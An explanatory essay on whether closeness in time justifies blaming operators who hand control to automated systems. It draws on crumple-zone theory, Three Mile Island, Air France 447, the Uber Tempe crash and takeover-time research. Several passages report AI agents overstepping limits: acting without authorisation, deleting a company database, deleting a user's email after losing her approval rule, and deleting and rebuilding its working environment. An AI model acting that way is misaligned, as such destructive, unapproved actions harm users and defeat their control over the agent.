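# Closeness in time as a ground for blaming the person who handed control to an automated system

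## What does it mean to hand off control, and what does "closest" mean?

An automated system does all or part of a job that a person would otherwise do, such as steering a car, holding an aircraft on course or sorting a mailbox. A handoff is any transfer of control between the person and the system, in either direction. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system at the time. When harm follows soon after a handoff, people often blame the operator, who was nearest to the harm. Whether nearness is a good reason for that blame is a question for moral philosophy, and courts, accident investigators and employers face it in practice.

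For decades the question mostly concerned pilots and people who ran industrial plants. It now applies to anyone who rides in an automated car or uses a software agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such programs fail their users, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and describes it as an increasingly prominent way for people to work with AI. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reported tests by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which the agent did something its user had not authorised in 19.2 per cent of runs. The damage can also be complete before anyone reacts. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, described a coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A professor who wanted an agent to renumber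 some pages lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In each case a person had given the system the job, and it is easy to say that the person should not have done so.

### Handing over and handing back

A person hands over control by engaging the system, as when a driver presses a button or a user gives an agent a task and access to some files. The system hands control back when it stops doing the job, with or without warning, and a person has to resume it.

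The most exact terms for handing off control come from driving automation. At Level 3 on the industry's standard scale, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must stay ready to step in. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness to take over, describes this as a change from primary operator to supervisor. In the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the same person has duties both in handing over control and in taking it back. The driver decides when it is appropriate to engage the system and, on engaging it, becomes the "fallback-ready user", who must respond in good time if the system signals for help.

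Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls such a person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. The formal warning that ends this state is a "transition demand", in which the vehicle's equipment demands that the user-in-charge assume control by the end of a set period. An older definition from SAE, the engineering body behind the scale of driving automation levels, sets no such period. Its "request to intervene" notifies the driver that he or she should "promptly" begin or resume driving.

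Because the same person hands over control and takes it back, that person is the nearest human whichever way control has just moved. The driver is nearest if a car hits a barrier moments after the driver engaged the system, and also if it hits the barrier moments after a transition demand, when the driver has just taken hold. Someone who blames by nearness alone would blame the driver in both cases, though the complaints are nearly opposite. In the first, the driver trusted the machine too readily, and in the second, the driver was too slow to replace it.

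It also matters who starts the transfer. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) separates takeovers that the system requests from those that the driver starts without a request, and notes that researchers have mostly studied the requested kind. In some handoffs, no human starts the transfer. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, imagine a crewless cargo ship controlled by an operator on shore. The operator sees a collision coming, but the data link fails before the operator can change the ship's course. The ship switches itself to autonomous operation and hits a crewed vessel, killing several people. The operator was the last human to have control but never chose to give it up.

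With software agents the chain can be longer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists three arrangements, in which a human delegates to an agent, an agent to another agent, or an agent to a human. When one agent passes work to another, the nearest human may be whoever typed the original instruction, perhaps much earlier. An agent often hands control back by asking for approval, and it can fail to ask. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest deletions from her email but to do nothing until she agreed. According to SmarterArticles, the inbox was too large for the model's working memory, the rule about approval appears to have been lost as the agent condensed the inbox, and the agent began deleting messages when it should first have handed control back to Yue.

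### Three kinds of closeness

"Closest" can mean at least three things. Closeness in time is the interval between a person's act and the harm. Closeness in space is the distance from the person to the harm, or to the machine that causes it. Closeness in causal steps is the number of events that link the act to the harm. We rarely need to tell them apart in an ordinary road accident, because a driver who turns into a cyclist acts a second before the harm, from a metre or two away, with almost no events in between.

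An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how automation separates them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and no crash occurred.

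The assistant was the closest person in time to the car's mistake, since no human did anything later that affected its movement, but was over a thousand miles away, much farther than the people on the pavement. Closeness in causal steps is harder to judge, because it depends on how we classify the assistant's reply. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff as people who answer specific questions from the car with advice that the driving system "can decide to use or reject". On that description, the software's own decision came between the assistant's "No" and the car's movement. Koopman disagrees in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He thinks there is a case for saying that the car drops to Level 2, where a human shares the driving, for a few tens of seconds while it waits for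 help, and then returns to full automation. If he is right, every query briefly hands control back to a human and then over to the car again, whereas on Waymo's account no handoff took place. The dispute over causal steps is therefore partly about whether the assistant ever had control.

The people who designed and approved the car's software also acted weeks or months before the Austin incident, and their decisions may still turn out to explain more of it than those of the person who typed "No". In December 2025 Waymo had informed the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the defect could cause a car to pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping, which is what happened in Austin. Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy in November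 2025. Most of the incidents came after that, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

People also dispute how much distance in space matters. In a report on remote assistance for driverless cars, Senator Markey's office objected to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, arguing partly that greater distance from the vehicles brings higher risks. Waymo gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. That difference is small for someone answering a question about a stationary car, though the median doesn't show how slow the worst connections are. Distance mattered more plainly in Yue's case. She saw the deletions as they happened, but reacting promptly was not enough, because she could not stop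 them from her phone and had to run to the computer on which the agent was working.

### Cause, fault, blame and liability

Asking who is responsible for an accident can mean several things. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, uses the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest is plainly a cause of the breakage, but a host who comes back from the kitchen and demands to know who is responsible probably also wants to know whose fault it was, whom to blame and perhaps who will pay.

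The usual legal test for a cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out, is whether the harm would have happened but for the act. Anything that passes is a but-for cause, and most harms have a great many. The test has a known weakness. If two faults occur together and each alone would have wrecked the car, the car would have crashed without either one, so neither passes. Porter and colleagues therefore prefer a broader condition: a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. They also treat being a cause as a matter of yes or no, with no rank for the nearest. (Lawyers do speak of a "proximate cause", though despite its name it need not be the nearest one.)

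Fault is a failure to meet a standard of conduct. A guest whose elbow hits a vase is at fault if they were dancing on the furniture, but not if someone else pushed them.

Blame is moral criticism of a person for a fault. People also say that a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets that usage aside as merely causal. Porter and colleagues give four conditions that must hold for a person to deserve blame. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, have had enough control to choose in practice not to be, have been reasonably able to foresee what would follow, and have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others are entitled to expect. Their shore operator does not meet the control condition for steering, because the link was down and no signal could reach the ship. If the operator could have raised an alarm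 with the other crew and did not, he or she could still be blamed for that omission.

A person can be at fault without being blameworthy when the duties of a role are too demanding. A driver who has a duty to take over instantly but takes several seconds has failed to meet the standard. Porter and colleagues call the expectation of instantaneous takeover unrealistic, and a person who could not have met a standard is a poor target for moral criticism. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from cases like this, and describes an operator who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

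Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. It often depends on fault. In negligence law, for example, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty was meant to prevent that kind of harm. But liability can also exist without fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product however careful it was. A court can therefore have good reason to make someone pay even when nobody should blame them.

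### Ana and Ben

An invented pair of cases isolates closeness better than real accidents do, because in real accidents the person who was closest usually differs from everyone else in other ways too.

Ana and Ben own the same model of car, with the same automated driving system. One morning each sets out alone, makes the same checks, knows the same facts about the system and the road, and hands over control. Months earlier, the manufacturer shipped a software update with a fault that makes the car swerve only when it encounters a certain pattern of road markings. Ana's car encounters the pattern 8 seconds after she hands over control, and Ben's after 3 hours. Neither driver has any warning or chance to correct the swerve. Each car injures one person, and the injuries are equally severe.

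Both handoffs are but-for causes, because the software would not have been steering if Ana or Ben had kept hold of the wheel. Both drivers were in the same seat, at the same distance from the harm, and the same number of steps connects each handoff to each injury. If it was careless to trust this system at all, it was equally careless of both. The cases differ only in how much time passed between the handoff and the harm. Even so, a newspaper account of Ana's crash would probably begin with her pressing the button, while an account of Ben's might not mention the button.

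The engineers and managers who shipped the update were far from the crash in both time and space. But they were hardly further from it than the drivers in causal steps, since the faulty code and the decision to engage it both directly caused the same swerve. The example leaves open how well they tested their work, which could change what they deserve but not how close they were to the crash.

Is Ana more to blame than Ben, and is either of them more to blame than whoever shipped the update? The conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues give don't include closeness in time or space. Anyone who thinks Ana is more to blame than Ben must therefore either add closeness to those conditions or show that it is relevant to one of them.

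## Which operators have taken the blame when automation failed?

Real operators are seldom as blameless as Ana and Ben. After most accidents, an investigator can find something the operator did wrong, and usually also mistakes by the people who designed the system, bought it or trained its users. Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, studied how the public divides responsibility among these people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that much of it falls on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over what the system did.

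### The moral crumple zone

The name comes from car design, where a crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the people inside absorb less of the force. In Elish's comparison, the operator is the part that collapses, and the technology is what it protects. People treat the operator as the defective component and go on regarding the technology as faultless.

Elish allows that operators can end up with the blame by accident or by intention, but she is mostly interested in arrangements that produce this result without anyone planning it. One is certification, because under the American rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. No certificate covers confusion between pilot and autopilot, so if that confusion causes a crash, only the pilot can be said to have failed. American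 regulations have also for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, though software now does most of the flying. Elish objects that control has spread among many people and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She adds that "human error" usually means an operator's error, although designers' errors are human errors too.

Elish's claims are narrower than some retellings. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) presented her concept as a finding that operators absorb all of the responsibility in accidents involving automated systems, however small their part. Elish wrote only that people "may" misattribute responsibility to the operator, and that some automated systems produce no crumple zone. She was writing about the cultural perception of blame, chiefly in the United States, not legal liability.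 She did not argue against automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

Her evidence consists of case studies. She took the facts of well-known accidents from published histories and official reports and compared them with newspaper and broadcast coverage.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for about three months when part of its core melted on 28 March 1979. Some of the decisions that led to this had been made weeks earlier. In Elish's account, filters in the cooling water pipes had repeatedly given trouble, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with the problem. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves and recording the tests, to save time and money. Two days before the accident, someone finished a routine test and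 left a valve closed that should have been open, which disabled part of the backup cooling.

At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. As designed, the automatic safety system shut down the reactor, started auxiliary pumps and opened a relief valve to let off pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.

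Alarms were now sounding and flashing all over the control room. No instrument showed the operators directly how much cooling water they had, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the water drained away. They concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the remaining pumps that the automation had started. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted. No death has been traced directly to the accident.

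The operators had taken control from the automation without being asked, and that was the last important human decision before most of the damage. Mike Gray, a journalist who covered the accident, said in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. That may well be right, and it makes their decision a but-for cause. But the water would not have drained away if the relief valve had closed, and the operators would probably have kept the pumps running if the control room had had a water gauge.

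The press quickly blamed the operators. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later reported on the accident, an Associated Press story opened by claiming that the operators had unintentionally made a small accident much worse because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. The story mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control, and that control rooms in general were often badly designed. Elish notes that much of the coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the Commission. The management and the Commission, which ran and regulated the plant, had made some of the earlier decisions themselves.

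The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems and a faulty "mindset" at the plant, but it also wrote early in the same report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. So the headlines were accurate about the operators' last decision, but they left out the managers and designers, whose failures were also human.

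### Air France 447, 2009

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with pitot tubes, external probes that ice can block. Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002, according to an Associated Press investigation recalled in Newsday (2026). Air France crews had repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. Airbus was beginning to replace the tubes on this model, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

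The pilots made all their mistakes in under five minutes. Ice crystals blocked the tubes, so the autopilot lost reliable airspeed readings and disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode called Alternate Law, in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) An alarm alerted the crew to the change, but they had no advance warning. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice announced a stall, but he kept trying to climb instead of lowering the nose to recover.

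The design of the cockpit made the confusion worse, because neither pilot could feel through his own stick what the other was doing. One pushed forward while the other pulled back. The senior pilot returned from his rest but could not sort out the situation. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees, but it reached about 41. That reading was so extreme that the computer rejected it as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

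#### The investigation and the press

France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012. As Elish summarises it, they concluded that the frozen tubes started the chain of events and the crew's responses ultimately produced the crash, with system feedback and training among the other causes. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN described the crew's "total loss of cognitive control", a phrase from the report, and mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognised the problem with the tubes.

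Elish treats this as a case of the press narrowing a broader finding. How far that is true depends on the BEA's report, which journalists have read differently. MIT Technology Review wrote that the investigators blamed a mix of poor system design and insufficient training. Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal as *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), wrote that the report focused mainly on the pilots' actions. If Reuters is right, the headlines fairly summarized the investigators' emphasis, and the narrowing began in the report itself.

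#### From acquittal to conviction

The pilots had died, so no court could try them. The French courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of involuntary manslaughter despite what the pilots did. Their answer changed several times, according to a list of key dates from the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The investigating judges dropped the case in August 2019, but a chamber of the appeal court sent it to trial in May 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023, prosecutors appealed ten days later, and the appeal court heard the case from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026 it convicted both companies and fined each of them 225,000 euros, the maximum.

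In the Rio-Paris crash case, prosecutors asked at the first trial for the charges against Air France and Airbus to be dropped, but then lodged the appeal themselves, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) reported that the two companies clashed in their closing arguments over the role of the pilots.

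Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that in 2023 the trial court found some errors of "imprudence" by the companies, but "no indisputable link of causality" between those errors and the accident. Manslaughter requires both, so the court acquitted them. On that view, the pilots' mistakes came between the companies' conduct and the deaths, and nobody could be sure that the pilots would have acted differently if the companies had been more careful.

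The Cour d'appel de Paris' summary of the faults it found, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), attributes four to Airbus and two to Air France. The court held that Airbus should have had the cockpit display show a simple message in the first seconds explaining where the failure came from, and should have introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. Airbus had also rated the failure of the tubes as "major", when a rating of "hazardous" would have made it possible to ground the aircraft, and had been slow to warn the airlines. Air France had not trained its crews properly for this failure and had not learned enough from the crews who had already experienced it.

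The court said of each fault, in nearly the same words, that it had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to creating the situation that made the deaths possible. This wording separates how many steps lie between an act and a harm from how sure we can be that the act contributed. By calling the companies' contribution indirect, the court accepted that their decisions were many steps away from the crash, but it did not accept that this distance made the contribution doubtful. It also rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' faults were the only cause and had broken the causal chain, saying that the argument did not survive an examination of the file.

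This reasoning has the same weakness that made the case fail in 2023. We can be certain that a clearer message or better training would have mattered only if we are certain that these pilots would then have reacted correctly. The summary asserts that they could have, but it cites experts only for the narrower point that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. That shows the crew could have done something useful. Whether they would have done it is a judgement about how frightened people behave, though not a reckless one, since training is meant to help people react correctly when they are frightened.

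DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quoted the court as finding the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". Taken literally, this goes further than the summary's wording, because an indirect contributor need not be the only one. The phrase makes more sense as a statement about who should answer for the deaths than as a claim that the pilots played no part in causing the crash. Daniele Lamy, who heads an association of victims' families, took it that way, saying the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". A pilots' union told reporters that it would be unacceptable to hold only the pilots responsible and ignore the systemic failures.

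Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal the conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and stressed that the new ruling contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France said that it would appeal too. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a second full retrial was possible if the Court of Cassation found fault with the verdict. Each company's fine amounts to only a few minutes of its revenue. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and leads a Brazilian victims' association, wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case was against the companies as institutions.

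### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account.

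Uber had made several of the decisions that contributed to the crash months earlier. Its engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although its test drivers met them routinely and its training course covered them. The company had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, mainly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its standard system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three.

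In the autumn of 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Previously, one operator had watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. Now one person did both. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, they caught 18 operators over about ten months breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

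Vasquez put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive began. It streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. About nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging. She took the wheel within three seconds and re-engaged the system shortly afterwards. She received no further requests to take over.

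| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg for the first time and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
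| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because she has steered | Steers left |

According to the NTSB's data, the system was still driving when the alert sounded before the crash, and the alert meant that the car was about to slow down. Control passed to Vasquez only because she turned the wheel, two hundredths of a second before the impact. Some accounts say that the car handed control back to her at the last second, which the data do not support. That story probably arose because Uber's design depended on the operator to act once the system registered an emergency. But the system gave her no signal during the second in which she was supposed to step in.

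If the car had returned control with 0.2 seconds to go, it would be absurd to blame Vasquez for the collision, because nobody can do anything useful in that time. The case against her concerns the seconds before, when it was her job to be watching. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

#### Who faced charges

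Soon after the crash, the local police chief said in a newspaper interview quoted by Elish that Uber was probably not at fault. The chief did not rule out charges against the driver. News coverage also began to focus on the driver after video from inside the car came out. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

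The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and American law bars lawyers from using its reports in civil suits for damages. The simulations suggest that the Volvo's own braking would probably have prevented the crash too, so the fact that Vasquez could have prevented it by watching is not enough to explain why the NTSB ranked her failure above the others. Watching was her assigned task, which may explain the ranking better than her place in the sequence of events does.

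### Amazon's coding agent, 2025

In the software cases, the company that makes the tool sometimes also explains the failure. In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was interrupted in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and that the agent had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

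The "user" here was a member of Amazon's own staff, and the error was in the permissions given to the tool, some time before the damage. The broad permissions and the agent's drastic choice of action both pass the but-for test, because the agent would have deleted nothing important if either had been different. Amazon sells the agent, so it has an obvious reason to mention only the permissions. It also said that it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. That is a sensible remedy, but it suggests that the earlier procedure let one person's mistake go unchecked, which is a failure of the organisation as much as of the user.

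This is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than the others, because Amazon named no individual and outsiders cannot know whether anyone at the company suffered for it. But it shows how easily the word "user" can stand in for decisions about access, review and design that several people made at different times.

### But some of these operators were at fault

A critic of Elish can fairly object that calling these people crumple zones makes them sound innocent. Vasquez was watching television at work in a car that could kill people. The Air France pilots held the nose up through repeated stall warnings. On this view, the public blamed them because they did their jobs badly, and would have blamed them even if they had been further from the accident.

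The objection is strongest in the Tempe case. Porter and colleagues' four conditions for blame were causation, control, foresight and failure to meet a duty, and Vasquez seems to meet all of them to some degree. She could have prevented the death with ordinary attention. Her training had covered pedestrians who step into the road, and Uber's rules forbade phones. The NTSB called her behaviour automation complacency, which is the drop in attention that comes from watching a system that almost never fails, and she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Such complacency would excuse a wandering mind, but it is a much weaker excuse for starting a television show before the car had left the garage.

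The operator's fault does not reduce Uber's. The investigators pointed out that people are very bad at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation improves. Uber made one person the main safeguard, removed the colleague beside her and seldom checked the camera, so it failed to protect the public against the lapse that occurred. The more predictable her inattention was, the worse Uber's decisions look. After the crash, Uber took precautions that it could mostly have taken before anyone died. It put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and kept the Volvo's braking active.

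At Three Mile Island the objection is much weaker. The operators made a bad decision because they relied on readings that would have misled most people in their position, so they did not meet the foresight condition in any strong sense. The Air France crew fall somewhere in between. Elish concedes that they had enough information to react, but says the system had left them poorly placed to act on it. Two of the three had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than handling the controls, and the appeal court found that Air France had not trained them for this failure. If they fell below the standard of their profession, some of the blame belongs to the people who should have prepared them.

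Elish's word "misattributed" can mean that an operator who did nothing wrong took the blame, which fits Ana and perhaps the operators at Three Mile Island. It can also mean that an operator who did do something wrong took some of the blame that belonged to others. The second meaning is easier to defend, and it is the one that fits Tempe, where Vasquez faced a criminal court and Uber did not. But it requires some way of measuring how much blame each party deserves, which Elish does not supply.

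### What a handful of chosen cases can show

Elish chose accidents in which she thought a crumple zone had formed. This is a reasonable way to introduce the idea, and it shows that crumple zones can form. It doesn't show how often they do, because nobody has counted the accidents in which the blame went to a manufacturer or an employer. The appeal court's ruling on Air France 447 is one example, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* a jury put part of the fault for a crash on the maker of the driver-assistance system. Elish's evidence about the press is also thin, consisting of a few headlines and stories for each accident rather than a systematic count of the coverage.

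She does discuss one case in which the operator did not take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician who typed commands quickly could trigger a software fault that made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technician then gave the dose again. The technician was as close in time to the harm as anyone could be, yet a New York Times headline blamed a computer mistake, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

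Elish suggests that this was partly because the news came out slowly. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the public reports, and by then investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. She also notes that the technician could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that the machine had plainly failed to perform as designed. Any of these could explain the result, and we can't tell which from a single case. If the delay explains it, early coverage of an accident is poor evidence of where responsibility lies, and we should expect blame to move away from the operator as investigators learn more. That happened with Air France 447, though the shift took seventeen years and may yet be reversed. It did not happen in Tempe, where prosecutors charged Vasquez the year after investigators published a long list of Uber's failings in November 2019.

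The concept of a crumple zone is also easy to apply too broadly. Elish applies it to several accidents in which other drivers hit Google's self-driving cars from behind. She suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people around them expected, so the human drivers took the blame for a shared misunderstanding. This is possible, but she offers no evidence that the cars behaved this way in those accidents. If any human who takes the blame near a machine counts as a crumple zone, the concept can no longer be used to tell unfair blame from fair blame.

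These cases are also hard to use as evidence about closeness, because the operators were near to the harm, easy to identify, and assigned to prevent it, and the one in Tempe appeared on video at the moment of the crash. The public may have blamed them for any of these reasons. Sometimes a victim pursues the nearest human because that is the person the law allows them to sue. MIT Technology Review described a Hong Kong tycoon who lost more than $20 million through an automated investment platform and, with no legal framework for suing the technology, went after the man who had sold it to him.

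## How much can a person do in the seconds after control comes back?

Porter and colleagues hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control to avoid it in practice. An operator who has just taken over from an automated system is holding the controls but may not have that much control. That depends on how many seconds remain and how many the operator needs to avoid the harm.

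Some crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, show the difference. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and adjusts speed while the driver must keep watching the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Its report *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives detailed data for eleven of them. In all eleven, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the eleven drivers received no alert about their engagement until the last minute before the crash, so most of them seem to have satisfied the car's checks. Those checks detected hands on the wheel, and a driver can pass them without noticing a fire engine parked ahead.

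### The steps of a takeover

A person who takes over must first notice that something has changed, either from an alert or because the vehicle is behaving oddly. The person then has to look in the right place, understand what is there and how it is moving, and decide whether to brake, steer or do nothing. After acting, the person still has to stabilise the vehicle, because a sharp turn of the wheel at speed can cause a second emergency.

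These steps overlap, and people do not always take them in order. A startled driver may brake before knowing why. The crew of Air France 447 had the controls for over four minutes and apparently never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to take over, or from the start of the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first action. This leaves out the time spent stabilising the vehicle, and a driver who acts before understanding the situation can still record a short time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of takeovers in real driving, cites earlier experiments in which takeover time alone did not show whether a takeover was safe, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affected driving performance. Researchers therefore also record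 how hard drivers brake and steer, and how much room they leave around an obstacle.

A review of mathematical models of takeovers, cited in the same study, concluded that drivers respond to a takeover much as they do to an emergency in ordinary driving. In the most promising models, the driver gathers evidence of danger until there is enough to trigger a response. A driver who was looking at a phone starts with none of this evidence.

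### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest comparison of takeover times, is a meta-analysis that pools mean times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. It compares pairs of conditions within the same study, which holds most other things constant, and also looks for correlations across studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age.

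*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The range is wide partly because experimenters asked people to do different things. Responding to a loud alarm while watching the road is very different from taking over after reading, with plenty of time to do so.

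Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports, from earlier meta-analyses, that each extra second of lead time (the time to collision at the moment of the request) adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. A driver given ten seconds rather than five will on average respond 1 to 1.5 seconds later and still have at least 3.5 seconds more to spare. A slow takeover in an experiment with a long lead time is therefore poor evidence that the driver could not have been quicker. Zhang and colleagues called for more research on the difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so.

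These figures may not carry over to real roads. Most of the experiments used driving simulators, which let researchers repeat a dangerous event safely, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. TD2D, a public dataset from 2025, broadens the simulator evidence by recording distracted drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. But participants in an experiment know that something is likely to happen within the hour, while a car owner may go months without needing to take over. The practice effect in the meta-analysis also suggests that the first takeover will be slower than later ones.

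### Why the average hides the slow drivers

The 2.72 seconds is an average of averages. Even the slowest result, 19.79 seconds, is the mean of a group, so some people in that group probably took longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, warned in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual participants could have been much slower than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

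If nine drivers take 2 seconds to respond and a tenth takes 9.2, their mean response time is 2.72 seconds. A designer who allowed 5 seconds would leave a generous margin over the mean, but one driver in ten would still respond too late.

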